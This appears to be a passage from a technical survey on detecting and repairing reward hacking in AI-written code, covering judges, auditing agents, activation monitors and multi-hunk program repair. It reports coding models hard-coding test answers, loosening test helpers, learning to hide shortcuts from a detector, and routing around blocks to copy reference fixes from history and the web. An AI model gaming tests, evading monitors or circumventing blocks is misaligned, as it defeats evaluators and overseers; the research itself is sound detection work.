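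A judge that is asked for supporting code can point to a line. But the human reviewers checked the verdicts, so the comparison doesn't show how often the judge quoted the right code, or all of it. A judge could quote C and T, miss G and H, and still be counted as correct.

Contest programs are short, and Gabor and colleagues expect detection to be harder in large codebases. They cite the ImpossibleBench results, in which judges did substantially worse on repository tasks than on contest problems. Held-out tests keep one clear advantage over judges, because a persuasive comment in the code cannot affect a test's result.

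### Audits that write their own tests

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, combine a judge with tests. An auditing agent reads the submission, looks for something wrong and then has to prove it by writing a test that the submission fails. The audit has five steps:

1. The agent sets up three copies of the repository: one with the submission, one with the reference solution and one with no patch at all. Official tests that pass on the unpatched copy are no evidence that the submission works.
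2. It breaks the task description into requirements that a test could check, and notes which of them the official tests cover.
3. It searches the submission for "ghost branches", which are paths that no official test runs, for signs of reward hacking, and for ordinary defects.
4. For each suspected problem, it writes a test that must fail on the submission and pass on the reference solution.
5. It writes a report with a verdict and an explanation of why the official tests missed the problem.

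A second agent then reviews each new test against the task description and rejects any that require behaviour not in the description. A test that survives this review is called a "witness", and one witness is enough to refute the submission.

Step 3 comes closest to locating a hack. The agent is instructed to compare the strings and numbers in the submission with those in the official tests, and to look for changes to helper code that the tests rely on. The instructions also recommend mutation testing, in which a tool makes small deliberate changes to the code and checks whether any test fails. In the shop example, F is a ghost branch, the answers in T match the expected values in the tests, and H is a changed helper. Mutation testing would point to G, because with a tolerance of £1, small changes to the tax calculation don't make any test fail. So a thorough audit could probably find all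 five parts even if no visible test fails.

Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.5 audit 4,487 submissions that had passed the official tests of five benchmarks. The submissions came from recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The auditor refuted 1,545 of them, or 34.4%. The rate ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, which had only 28 submissions. These totals include honest omissions as well as hacks. They also count whole submissions, so they don't show how often the auditor cited the right lines, even though its instructions require a file and line number for every ghost branch.

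The audit depended heavily on looking at the submission. On three of the benchmarks, extra tests written from the task description, the official tests and the reference solution, before any submission was seen, caught only 13.4% of the submissions that the full audit refuted. Adding audits of up to three submissions per task, and running the resulting witnesses on every other submission for that task, raised the share to 72.4% at about 15% of the cost of auditing everything. This approach was less selective, as the full audit had refuted only about half of the submissions that it refuted.

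### Changing the special-cased input

If a branch seems to exist for one test, a simple check is to change the input slightly and see whether the code still works. The audit instructions recommend this for any suspicious special case. In the shop example, one could add a gram to the weight of a parcel from the table. C no longer matches the parcel, so F returns £5.00 and the price jumps.

Yao and colleagues describe a submission that shows this on real code. Open Library, an online book catalogue, lets users attach notes to a book. When two records for the same book merge, a note can collide with one that already exists at the destination. The task was to keep both notes, move any others that could move, and report how many collisions had occurred. The official test contained exactly one collision, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a branch that cancelled the whole update and returned 1.

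The auditor wrote three tests. One varied the number of collisions, which the constant could not match. Another combined a collision with a note that was free to move, and the submission failed to move it. The third called a helper function directly and showed that it still deleted colliding notes. Together, the tests showed that both the branch that returned the constant and the helper, which the agent had left unchanged, needed fixing. A search for special cases would have missed the helper because it contained nothing suspicious.

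Yao and colleagues judge only what the code does, without claiming a motive. The task description says that the example records "one failure", so the 1 could be a misreading, and another sentence can be read to mean that the whole update should be cancelled.

Some faults have no branch to perturb because the necessary code is missing. In a task for Navidrome, a music server, the same model added a field for album images to the program but never created the matching database column. The auditor found the gap by checking the requirements one at a time. The repository's own tests would also have caught it, since several failed with an error that named the missing column, but the benchmark ran only one test. It is worth running the tests that the grader left out before trying more elaborate methods.

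Perturbation also needs an oracle, meaning some way to know what the new output should be. A jump in the output is suspicious, but it doesn't show whether the new output is wrong. The auditor could run a benchmark's reference solution, but a developer with an unfinished project normally doesn't have one. When there is no reference solution, the instructions allow the agent to rely on the task description, the behaviour of the existing code and independent tests.

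Even a reference solution can be an unreliable basis for a test. In a task for the monitoring tool Updo, the description didn't specify whether a counter of successful checks should reset before or after the program reports a recovery. The reference solution reported 0, and all seven audited submissions reported 2. A test based on the reference would have led a repair tool to change seven working programs. Yao and colleagues therefore ignore a failure if the description doesn't state the requirement and most of the models skipped it. They found at least one such ambiguity in 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, one of the five benchmarks. They acknowledge that the rule has a drawback, because models may also skip a clear requirement when they expect no credit for it.

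### Reading the model's activations

The remaining approach monitors the model as it writes. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally for each piece of text. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which had up to three turns to solve each contest problem. The model could edit the tests in one setting but only read them in the other. The prompts encouraged shortcuts by telling it to make the tests pass "by any means necessary". About a fifth of the 173,561 runs contained a shortcut.

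GPT-5.4 labelled most of the runs from their final files, and a simple rule labelled the rest. A run counted as positive if it contained an attempted shortcut, whether or not it worked. Monitors trained only on successful hacks usually ranked attempted hacks below honest runs when the model could edit the tests. A failed hack still leaves gamed code behind, so the broader label would suit a repair tool better.

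The main version of the monitor scores every token (a word or part of a word) and averages the eight highest scores. A combined version adds other readings of the activations and 22 features of the final code and tests, such as whether expected outputs appear in the solution. Jiang and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a run with a shortcut scores higher than an honest run on the same problem, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The combined monitor reached 0.997 and added about 8 milliseconds per run.

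Much simpler methods came close. The 22 features of the files reached 0.985 without the activations. Where the model could edit the tests, checking whether it had done so reached 0.920, and classifying what the edit had changed reached 0.988. Where the tests were read-only, neither check did better than guessing. The activations helped more at a strict threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the combined monitor caught 99% of shortcuts, while the file features alone caught about 75%. The shortcuts were also unusually easy to spot, since 93% of the gamed solutions in the read-only setting had a comment naming the shortcut.

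A repair tool would get only a single number for the whole submission. The eight highest-scoring tokens might point to the gamed lines, but the labels cover whole runs and nobody has checked the tokens against known hack sites. In 150 of the positive runs, the program passed the hidden tests, so there was no wrong behaviour to fix. Nearly all of these programs had extra branches for the visible inputs, which a developer might want to delete even though no test fails because of them.

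Another version of the monitor feeds the finished files through the model once more and reaches 0.998, so it could in principle examine a repository after the code is written. But the monitor transfers unevenly to hacks it hasn't seen. Removing test tampering from the training examples lowered AUC on test tampering from 0.968 to 0.764, while doing the same with hard-coded answers barely changed the result. On a different set of programming problems, the main version fell to 0.634. A monitor trained on lookup tables might therefore catch T and miss H.

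### The monitor as a training penalty

Jiang and colleagues also used the monitor to discourage hacking during reinforcement learning. The model's reward was

reward = R − λψ

where R is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise, ψ is the monitor's score between 0 and 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. All of these runs used read-only tests and a prompt that permitted shortcuts.

Without the penalty, 82% to 91% of passing solutions were hacks. With the penalty weight λ at 2 or 10, this fell to between 1% and 5%, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of all attempts to 27–32%. With λ at 0.5, the penalty was too weak to help, and 81% of passing solutions were hacks. A typical hack scored 0.88 on the monitor, so its reward was 1 − 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.56, still higher than the reward of about −0.08 for a typical failed attempt.

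Training against a detector can also teach a model to evade it. A simple detector based on word counts worked at first, but by step 240 the model had largely stopped writing the comments that revealed its shortcuts, and the detector scored 339 of 344 shortcuts below 0.5. The activation monitor, which wasn't used in that training, still flagged 96% of them. When the activation monitor supplied the penalty, it remained accurate for the 360 steps the researchers tried. They warn that longer training or a stronger model might defeat it, and they didn't test deliberate attacks.

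A penalty that also falls on honest code can do harm. One rival monitor prompted the model to say whether it had responded truthfully and read its activations at the answer. With a penalty based on this monitor, the share of attempts with an empty solution file rose from 41% at step 120 to 90% at step 360, and hacking disappeared along with nearly all other solutions. A version trained on better labels avoided this collapse.

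Even when the penalty worked well, "honest" meant only that the judge found no shortcut. About two in five honest passes still failed the hidden tests. Those programs contain ordinary bugs, and a repair tool could begin repairing them in the usual way if it had the hidden tests.

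## What does retrieved context add to a repair, and what would it add for a hack?

Once somebody has located a fault, a repair tool must decide what to write there. The fix may need an identifier, expression or pattern from elsewhere in the code, which repair researchers call a *repair ingredient*. *RAP-Gen* (Wang, Joty and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier studies in which 3% to 17% of commits consisted of code that the project already contained. Repair tools supply these ingredients through *retrieval augmentation*, which means searching for relevant code or text and adding it to a model's input before the model writes a patch.

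Retrieval helps most when the code it finds is sound. If an agent has been gaming its tests, the same file may contain more gamed code.

### How MultiMend searches a file

Many learned repair tools show the model only the faulty lines and the function around them. Gharibi and colleagues add up to five more lines from the same file. For each buggy hunk, MultiMend goes through the following steps:

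1. It splits the file into the buggy hunk, the surrounding context and everything else. The surrounding context is normally the whole function that contains the hunk. If the hunk is outside any function, the context is the three lines before it and the three lines after it.
2. From everything else, it drops blank lines, lines that contain only punctuation, repeated lines and any line identical to the buggy hunk.
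3. It runs each remaining line through an embedding model, which turns the line into a list of 384 numbers, called a vector. Lines with similar content get similar vectors.
4. It embeds the buggy hunk in the same way and compares its vector **a** with the vector **b** of each line, using cosine similarity: (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|). A value of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means that they have little in common.
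5. It keeps the five most similar lines, or fewer if fewer than five score above 0.5.
6. It joins the pieces in a fixed order: the programming language, the buggy hunk, the retrieved lines and the surrounding context.

If the hunk is empty, because the fix only adds code, there is nothing to compare and MultiMend skips the search.

The limits keep the input short because the model accepts only 512 tokens, and every retrieved line takes up space that a long function might need. Gharibi and colleagues chose five and 0.5 after trying them on a small set of bugs, and they don't claim these are the best settings. They search one file instead of the whole project to save time, and argue that the buggy file still contains many of the useful ingredients.

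### What the extra lines changed

Two bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in open-source Java projects, show how the search can help. In the first, JacksonXml 5, a constructor makes a copy of an object but reuses the original's lookup object:

`_rootNameLookup = src._rootNameLookup;`

The fix has to create a new lookup object, but the name of its class doesn't appear in the constructor. The search found the line that declares the field, `protected final XmlRootNameLookup _rootNameLookup;`, which contains the name. The model then wrote `_rootNameLookup = new XmlRootNameLookup();`, exactly as the developers had.

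In the second bug, Math 33, a method compares a number with zero but uses the wrong tolerance, `maxUlps`. The search found a similar comparison in another method of the same file:

`if (Precision.compareTo(entry, 0d, epsilon) < 0)`

This line gave the model the missing name, `epsilon`, and an example of how to use it. MultiMend fixed neither bug without retrieval.

Retrieval had the opposite effect on Chart 24, another bug in the collection. MultiMend found the correct patch without the extra lines, but adding them put too much emphasis on type casting in the input and moved a wrong patch up the list of candidates. The wrong patch passed the project's tests, so MultiMend accepted it, although the correct one was further down the list.

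Across 5,501 bugs in six benchmarks, MultiMend produced 2,204 correct fixes without retrieval and 2,227 with it, an increase of about 1%. It fixed 40 bugs only with retrieval and 17 only without it. Running both versions would give 2,244 correct fixes if the correct patches could be identified, but a test suite can't always distinguish them from incorrect ones, as Chart 24 shows.

Codeflaws, a large set of C programs from programming contests, accounted for 19 of the 23 extra fixes from retrieval. On the 835 bugs from Defects4J, retrieval added only one fix overall. Some programs had almost nothing to retrieve, such as those in QuixBugs, which are mostly single functions.

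Gharibi and colleagues' training method may also have limited the benefit of retrieved context. The training examples contained the buggy hunk and the surrounding function but no retrieved lines, because the dataset didn't include complete source files. The model was therefore not trained to use relevant lines or ignore irrelevant ones.

### Retrieving past fixes

RAP-Gen, an earlier system built on a larger version of the same model, retrieves a past repair instead of related lines. Its database pairs buggy code with the developers' fixes. For a new bug, RAP-Gen finds the pair with the most similar buggy code and adds that pair to the input. In one example, JavaScript code throws a plain string as an error. In the retrieved pair, another developer wrapped such a string in an `Error` object, and the same change fixes the new bug.

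RAP-Gen measures similarity by adding two scores, one based on shared words and names and the other on embeddings. Wang and colleagues measured how often the system's first answer exactly matched the developers' fix. Retrieval raised this rate from 53.46% to 54.15% on TFix, a set of JavaScript errors found by a code checker. On two sets of Java functions, it raised the rate from 21.61% to 24.80% and from 13.96% to 15.84%. When they retrieved bug-fix pairs at random, which gave the model irrelevant examples, the results on all three datasets were slightly worse than with no retrieval.

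The gain on Defects4J was much larger. Given the exact location of each bug, RAP-Gen correctly fixed 125 of 818 bugs, compared with 86 for the same model without retrieval. RAP-Gen's model, unlike MultiMend's, had learned to use retrieved examples during training. The examples were also close to the test bugs, because the makers of another tool had created them by automatically inserting bugs into earlier, correct versions of the same projects.

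RAP-Gen fixed 74 bugs when it used spectrum-based fault localisation, fewer than when it was given the exact location. Searching from the wrong line is likely to retrieve the wrong example, but the drop also includes patches written in the wrong place.

Nashid, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Multi-Hunk Patches*, tested retrieval with larger language models and harder bugs. Their benchmark, Hunk4J, contains the 372 bugs in Defects4J whose original fixes have two or more hunks. The prompt gave the model the buggy code, the exact location, a description of the problem and the failing tests with their error messages. For retrieval, the researchers added the five most similar multi-hunk patches that developers had made before fixing the bug.

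The table shows the share of bugs for which the first patch passed all the tests. The costs are for running all 372 bugs.

| What the prompt contained | o4-mini | Cost for o4-mini | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method around each hunk | 26.88% | $3.30 | 12.37% |
| The whole class | 23.66% | $35.47 | 11.56% |
| The whole file | 28.30% | $43.35 | 15.59% |
| Five past patches, matched by syntax tree | 23.66% | $13.25 | 11.02% |
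| Five past patches, matched as plain code | 31.18% | $7.26 | 20.16% |
| The same patches, plus feedback from errors | 35.75% | $14.63 | 24.46% |

The best form of retrieval helped both models, Llama more than the other. The two retrieval rows use the same embedding model and differ only in how they represent the code. Matching by syntax tree, a representation of the code's grammatical structure, lowered both scores. Nashid and colleagues attribute this to the embedding model's training on ordinary text sequences rather than trees. A later paper, *ReCode* (2025), argues that embedding a whole snippet at once also misses the code's structure. Its retrieval system therefore encodes code and text separately and first predicts what type of algorithm the program uses.

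Giving the model the whole file was expensive and less effective. Compilation failures among o4-mini's patches fell from 215 to 81, but patches that compiled and then failed the tests rose from 57 to 186, so only five more patches passed. The file evidently helped the model write valid code but gave it little information about what the code should do.

These percentages count plausible patches, which may not be correct. They come from one attempt per bug, so a difference of a few bugs could be due to chance.

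### What the feedback contributes

The researchers got the highest scores by adding feedback on failed patches to the next prompt. If a patch failed to compile, they included the compiler's message, and if it compiled but failed a test, they included the details of that failure. This raised the number of passing patches from 116 to 133 for o4-mini and from 75 to 91 for Llama, on top of the gain from retrieval.

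Feedback seems to have helped the two models in different ways. Fewer of o4-mini's patches failed tests (34, down from 59), though slightly more failed to compile. Fewer of Llama's patches failed to compile (201, down from 220), and about as many failed tests as before.

Much of this help would be unavailable or misleading for a hack. Compiler messages would still be useful, but there is no test failure to report while the hack is in place. If somebody removes the special cases, some visible tests will fail again, and their error messages will show exactly which outputs are missing. A model could use that information to write a general solution or to put the special cases back, and either patch would end the feedback loop.

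### Searching from a line of gamed code

Nobody seems to have tried MultiMend's search on gamed code, so its likely effect is a matter of inference. Suppose an agent has written a small library for reading dates and times, and somebody notices this line in one of its functions:

`if text == "3 May 2021": return (2021, 5, 3)`

Another function in the same file contains `if text == "half past six": return (6, 30)`. The two lines have the same form and purpose, so a similarity search that starts from the first has a good chance of finding the second. If a hack repeats one trick many times, a reviewer who finds one instance could use the search results as a list of other places to check.

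MultiMend instead gives the retrieved lines to the model as possible ingredients for the fix. If those lines are all special cases, the model gets several examples of code that compares the input with a fixed string and returns a fixed answer. In Chart 24, a pattern in the retrieved lines promoted a wrong patch that passed the tests. The same could happen in the date library, where the promoted patch might be another special case that passes the visible tests as easily as the old one.

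Using MultiMend to search for related hack sites would also require changing several of its settings. It discards lines identical to the buggy hunk because a copy of the bug doesn't help fix it, but a reviewer would want to find exact copies of a hack elsewhere in the file. It also searches only one file, so it would miss a weakened test or a changed configuration setting in another file.

Even a similarity search of the whole repository would miss parts of a hack that look different from the part it starts from. In the online shop example, the loosened test helper looks almost nothing like the lookup table, although both serve the same purpose. Similarity search also doesn't help when the problem is missing code. The SpecBench database failed because the agent never wrote a structure for its routines to share, and an empty hunk contains no code to search with.

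The age of the code might help separate good ingredients from bad ones. If an agent worked on an existing repository, the version from before it started can't contain its hacks. A repair tool could restrict its search to that version or rank older code higher. This would work less well in a project that an agent wrote from scratch, though some of the early code may still be sound, since agents often do legitimate work before they first try a hack.

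### Where to look for the intended behaviour

The repair for JacksonXml 5 was missing a name. In the date library, a repair tool needs to know what the function should do with dates that the tests don't mention. Similar lines in the same file are unlikely to contain this information, and the specification is a better place to look. For example, it might require the function to accept any date from 1900 onwards with the month written in full.

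Documentation and callers can also help. A caller is code that uses the function, and it may show which inputs to expect and what happens to the result. If a calendar passes every date in the user's diary to the date function, a list of three known dates isn't enough.

Some repair systems already search for this kind of context. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* describes two approaches in its survey of earlier work.

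According to this 2026 paper, one way to retrieve context is to follow the program's structure, using its call graph (a map of which functions call which) or other code dependencies. The other is to have a language model pick out relevant parts of the repository based on the problem description. For a hack, the second approach could start from a requirement instead of a suspicious line, so it wouldn't depend on what the gamed code looks like.

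These sources can also mislead. The agent that gamed the tests may also have written the callers and the documentation, and may have adapted both to the gamed function. A specification written before the agent started is safer, but it can be vague or incomplete, as in some of the tasks Yao and colleagues audited.

Hunk4J offers only limited evidence on how much such context helps, because every prompt included a description of the problem and the researchers didn't report results without it. Even with a description, an exact location and failing tests, the models left 64% of the bugs unfixed in the best setting. Today's models would probably do better, but with a hack they would have no failing tests and often no location.

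Past repairs could also help, but a version of RAP-Gen for hacks would need pairs of gamed and corrected code. Somebody could make these by inserting hacks into correct programs, much as RAP-Gen's examples were made by inserting bugs. Yao and colleagues' audits could provide more realistic pairs, because each submission they refuted has a reference solution for the same task, although many of those submissions contain honest omissions rather than hacks. A retrieved pair might show the model how to replace a lookup table with a general rule, but the model would still have to get the rule for the new program from that program's specification.

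### Comparison cases for a judge

Retrieved context might also help detect a hack before anyone tries to repair it. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested whether language-model judges detect hacks better when they see several coding conversations together. Its benchmark, TRACE, contains 517 conversations between a user and a coding agent, 249 of them without a hack. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the conversations, and three software engineers checked them. The hacks cover 54 categories, from altered tests to changed time limits.

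The judges examined either a single record or a group of five or ten. GPT-5.2, the best judge, had a macro F1 score of 45% on single records and 63% when it had other records for comparison. Macro F1 averages a judge's performance on hacked and honest records, and both missed hacks and false alarms lower it. Claude Opus 4.5 made no false alarms on single records but missed many hacks, and it improved by 34 percentage points when it saw ten records together.

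Most of the improvement came from going from one record to five. Judges also identified the type of hack more accurately when a larger share of the group's records were honest. This may be because honest records show what normal work looks like, which makes the unusual step in a hacked record easier to notice.

The comparison cases in TRACE were a random mixture, so the experiment doesn't show whether choosing similar cases would help more. Other attempts at the same task seem like a natural choice, and reinforcement learning already produces them, since the model usually tries each task several times. But if most of those attempts use the same hack, an honest attempt may look like the anomaly.

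Judges struggled with some hacks even with comparisons. They did fairly well on mechanical tricks, such as altered tests and code aimed at particular test cases, but much worse on hacks that depended on context, such as leaked information or misuse of a tool. Deshpande and colleagues analyzed individual answers and found that judges often excused a hack because the user had accepted the result or the agent had been open about its shortcut. Judges also tended to treat hollow implementations as poor engineering rather than hacks.

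These scores are much lower than those in EvilGenie, where GPT-5 missed almost no known hacks. The TRACE records are longer, averaging about 26 messages, and contain hacks designed to be subtle. TRACE's judges also read a conversation, whereas EvilGenie's read a finished contest program. A repair tool given only the finished code would lack much of the evidence in TRACE, including the steps that led to the hack.

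### When the search finds the fix itself

The most useful thing a repair tool could retrieve is the correct fix for the bug it is working on, but repair researchers take care to prevent this in their experiments. In RAP-Gen, Wang and colleagues retrieve examples from the training data, which contains the correct fix for every training bug. When training on a bug, they hide its fix from the search, because the model could otherwise copy it and learn nothing about repair. Nashid and colleagues likewise exclude the bug being repaired from their set of past patches.

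A coding agent that chooses its own context has no such filter unless somebody builds one. It can search the repository and its history, and often the web. Since many tasks come from bugs that developers have already fixed, the agent may find the original fix and submit it.

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin) describes how Poolside, a company that trains coding models, discovered that a model in training was looking up reference solutions. The model's score on SWE-bench Pro had jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. The task environments still contained later commits from each project's history, and the agent had been searching them for the solution. After the team removed those commits, agents looked for the projects on GitHub. When the team blocked GitHub, agents tried web archives and package registries. One tried to download a published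 version of the library it was supposed to fix, to read the relevant function there.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, who works on the code editor Cursor, measured the effect of closing these routes. An automated auditor examined 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. The agent found the fix on the public web in 57% of all runs and in the repository's history in 9%. When Jain's team removed the history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

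These figures suggest that Opus 4.8 could have solved many of the problems whose fixes it copied. If 63% of its successes relied on a retrieved fix, those successes account for about 55 of its 87.1 points, yet closing the routes lowered its score by only 14 points. The comparison is rough because the auditor may have made mistakes and the model may have remembered some fixes from training.

A model can also earn much of its training reward by finding and copying existing code. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MACO-RL*, trained models on several kinds of task at once, including CodeWorld, in which the agent adds a complete feature to an existing project. Agents recovered the missing code from build folders, installed packages and other copies left in the environment. In one early run, this happened in 12.33% of all CodeWorld attempts but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward.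 The difference may be due to how rare honest success was. In an initial check with a different model, about 83% of the CodeWorld tasks had no success in eight attempts. Zhang and colleagues then protected the test files and removed the copies they had identified.

A hack can consist of ordinary software engineering. In one CodeWorld-style task, the agent copied code from a parallel source folder and then fixed the import errors this caused. A developer who had accidentally deleted a feature might do the same, since they want a working program and can use any correct fix they are allowed to copy. But copying defeats the purpose of a benchmark score, which should show whether a model can work out a fix, and of a training reward, which should strengthen that ability.

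In one borderline case, an agent asked to reproduce an image-rendering program found a well-known small renderer on its author's website and used it for inspiration without copying it directly. Adams and colleagues decline to call this cheating, because recognising that a problem resembles one with a known solution is an important engineering skill. Jain similarly accepts that some evaluations should allow access to history and the web, if they are meant to test how well an agent uses a real project's context.

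Stating the rules in the task is one way to settle such cases. Adams and colleagues added an instruction not to use online solutions specific to the task or copy from other branches of the project. In early tests, this reduced copying but didn't eliminate it. Penalising an agent that still copies is also fairer when the task explicitly forbids it.

The sources that a benchmark should block may be the most valuable for correcting a hack. The repository's history could contain the original version of a weakened test, or a sound implementation that the agent later replaced, such as the earlier C compiler in the SpecBench run.

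## How is a patch built when a bug needs edits in several places?

After MultiMend retrieves its extra lines, its model generates a ranked list of candidate edits for each hunk. If a bug has one hunk, the tool tests the candidates in order until one passes. If it has several, the edits must also work together, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of hunks.

### From a million combinations to three hundred

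If a model writes t candidates for each of h hunks, they combine into t^h complete patches. With 100 candidates and three hunks, that makes 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 patches to compile and test. At one second each, testing them all would take more than 11 days. Gharibi and colleagues reduce the number to about h × t, which is 300 here, or five minutes' work. MultiMend goes through these steps:

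1. It looks for edits that appear in the candidate lists of all the hunks and applies each one everywhere at once, starting with those that rank highest overall. If the tests pass, it stops.
2. Otherwise, it takes the hunks in turn. While it tests candidates for one hunk, the hunks it hasn't reached yet keep their original code.
3. If a candidate makes some of the remaining failing tests pass, MultiMend keeps it as a partial patch and moves on to the next hunk.
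4. If no candidate helps, it leaves that hunk unchanged and moves on.
5. It stops when all the tests pass or when it has no candidates left.

Leaving a hunk unchanged can be the right choice, because an edit to a later hunk may make changing it unnecessary. For Cli 19, a bug from Defects4J, MultiMend left the first two hunks unchanged and added code at the third. The result was equivalent to the developers' patch, which changed several places.

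MultiMend combines ideas from two earlier tools. Gharibi and colleagues built it on the code of *T5APR* (2023), which tried only identical edits for bugs with several hunks. The second tool, *ITER* (Ye and Monperrus, 2023), kept partial patches and improved them step by step.

MultiMend was much less successful on multi-hunk bugs, correctly fixing 121 of 1,111 (11%), compared with 2,106 of 4,390 single-hunk bugs (48%). The search can also be slow. MultiMend's settings allow up to 500 candidates per hunk, and one bug needed 4,288 test runs before a patch passed, although the median across both kinds of bug was ten.

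### A bug with three hunks

Here is an invented example. A program for booking meeting rooms has three faulty lines:

```python
def length_in_minutes(start, end):           # times are in hours
    return end - start                       # hunk 1

def clash(a, b):                             # each booking is (start, end)
    return a[0] <= b[1] and b[0] <= a[1]     # hunk 2

def price(minutes):                          # £20 an hour
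    return minutes // 60 * 20                # hunk 3
```

Three tests fail. A booking from 9 to 10 should last 60 minutes, but the program returns 1. Bookings from 9 to 10 and from 10 to 11 should not clash, but the program reports that they do. Ninety minutes should cost £30, but the program drops the half hour and charges £20. Three other tests pass, including one in which two bookings overlap.

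MultiMend first looks for an edit that all three lists share. It puts a deletion at the top of every list, so it tries removing all three lines, which leaves functions with no body and a program that doesn't run. It then takes the hunks one by one:

| Stage | Edit that the search keeps | Failing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 3 |
| Hunk 1 | `return (end - start) * 60` | 2 |
| Hunk 2 | `return a[0] < b[1] and b[0] < a[1]` | 1 |
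| Hunk 3 | `return minutes / 60 * 20` | 0 |

Suppose the list for hunk 2 also contains `return False`. This edit makes the failing clash test pass, but it breaks the test with two overlapping bookings. The number of failures stays at two, so the edit is no improvement.

### What counts as progress

This search follows two rules. Tests that passed before must still pass, and an edit counts as progress if it reduces the number of failing tests. T5APR and MultiMend both apply the first rule to the finished patch. AVATAR (2018), an earlier repair tool, also applied it to partial patches, which had to make some failing tests pass without breaking any others.

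Ye and Monperrus use a looser condition for partial patches in ITER than AVATAR does, comparing only the number of failing tests before and after an edit. An edit that fixes five tests and breaks one would therefore count as progress in ITER but not in AVATAR. The looser rule allows a repair to temporarily make one part of the program worse, but it can also keep a harmful edit.

Even the stricter rule doesn't guarantee that a partial patch is right. AVATAR produced partial patches for 14 bugs, and a manual check found that only five of them correctly fixed part of the bug.

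ITER also uses each partial patch to search for the next location. After an edit reduces the number of failures, the tool reruns fault localisation with the Ochiai formula. In Math 46, the second faulty line first ranked 80th, then moved to the top after the first edit removed some of the failures.

In Chart 16, a bug that needs three edits, the number of failing tests fell from 8 to 6, then to 1, then to 0. Ye and Monperrus tested ITER on 35 bugs that needed edits in two to four places, and it repaired 17. A comparison of the rankings suggests that seven of those repairs depended on rerunning fault localisation.

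### When only one test fails

Counting failures works well in the booking example because each faulty line has its own failing test. Suppose the program has a single failing test instead. The test books a room from 9 to 10.30, books it again from 10.30, and passes only if the program accepts both bookings and charges £30 for the first.

This test passes only if all three lines are correct. The test still fails after the correct edit to hunk 1, so MultiMend discards the edit and restores the original line. The same happens at hunks 2 and 3. The correct combination is among the million possible patches, but MultiMend never tries it.

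Of the 35 bugs in Ye and Monperrus's comparison, ITER repaired 17 of the 23 with more than one failing test and none of the 12 with only one. When only one test fails, a partial patch can't reduce the number of failures without passing every test, which probably explains much of the difference.

Other tools repaired four of the 12. Two of those repairs were made by Hercules, which looks for similar code in several places and applies the same fix to each. This resembles MultiMend's first step, which applies all the edits together without requiring each one to show progress on its own.

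Too few tests can also end a search early. Without a test for the price of part of an hour, MultiMend would stop after fixing the first two hunks because every test would pass, even though customers would still be undercharged. Gharibi and colleagues often saw a change to one hunk satisfy the whole test suite, because developers don't always test every place that needs fixing. They conclude that multi-hunk repair needs stronger tests, both to find the relevant hunks and to guide the search from a partial patch to a complete one. A successful hack is the extreme case, because it leaves no failing tests and so the search has nothing to start from.

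### Measuring how different the edits are

The number of hunks is a crude measure of difficulty. Renaming a variable in five places is easier than making five unrelated changes. Nashid and colleagues therefore defined *hunk divergence*, which measures how much the edits in a patch differ from one another. They start with a score for each pair of hunks:

Div(h₁, h₂) = D_lex × (D_ast + γ × D_file) / (1 + γ)

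- D_lex measures how different the text of the two edits is, from 0 for identical text to 1 for no similarity.
- D_ast measures how far apart the edits are in the file's syntax tree. It is 1 if they are in different files.
- D_file measures how far apart the files are in the project's folders. It is 0 if both edits are in the same file.
- γ gives extra weight to the distance between files. Nashid and colleagues set it to 2.

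Suppose two edits are in different files, with D_lex = 0.9 and D_file = 0.25. Their pairwise score is 0.9 × (1 + 2 × 0.25) / 3 = 0.45.

The divergence of a whole patch P with n hunks is the average score over all pairs, multiplied by the natural logarithm of n:

Div(P) = ln(n) × average pairwise score

A patch with three hunks and pairwise scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 has an average score of 0.5, so its divergence is ln 3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.55. In Hunk4J, the median divergence is 0.42 and the highest is 1.60.

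The formula multiplies by the difference in text, so identical edits have a divergence of zero however far apart they are. MultiMend's first step targets patches made of such edits. But the formula doesn't measure whether one edit depends on another. The edits in the booking program look different but are independent, and edits that look alike may still have to match in some detail.

Nashid and colleagues calculate divergence from the developers' own patch, so a repair tool can't compute the exact value in advance. Divergence is more useful for explaining results than for planning a repair.

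### Success by distance

Nashid and colleagues also sort patches into five classes by where the edits are. The table shows results for o4-mini, the best of the six models they tested in 2025. Each figure is the share of Hunk4J bugs in that class for which o4-mini wrote a patch that passed all the tests. In the last column, the model also received examples of past patches and feedback from failed attempts.

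| Class | Where the edits are | Bugs | Model alone | With examples and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus | In one method | 59 | 49% | 64% |
| Cluster | In one file, but not all in one method | 185 | 24% | 34% |
| Orbit | In several files of one package | 67 | 24% | 28% |
| Sprawl | In different packages with several folder levels in common | 50 | 22% | 22% |
| Fragment | In packages with few or no folder levels in common | 11 | 0% | 27% |

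Success changes most between the first two classes. Once the edits are in different methods, the model alone does about equally well whether they are in one file, one package or several packages, except in the most scattered class. That class has only 11 bugs, so the 27% in the last column represents three repairs.

Divergence shows a similar pattern. For o4-mini alone, the median was 0.29 for bugs it fixed and 0.50 for bugs it didn't. These results don't separate the effect of distance from that of dissimilar edits, because patches in the more scattered classes also had higher divergence on average. The model had the exact location of every hunk, so its failures came from writing and combining the edits rather than finding the places to change.

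### Coding agents on multi-hunk bugs

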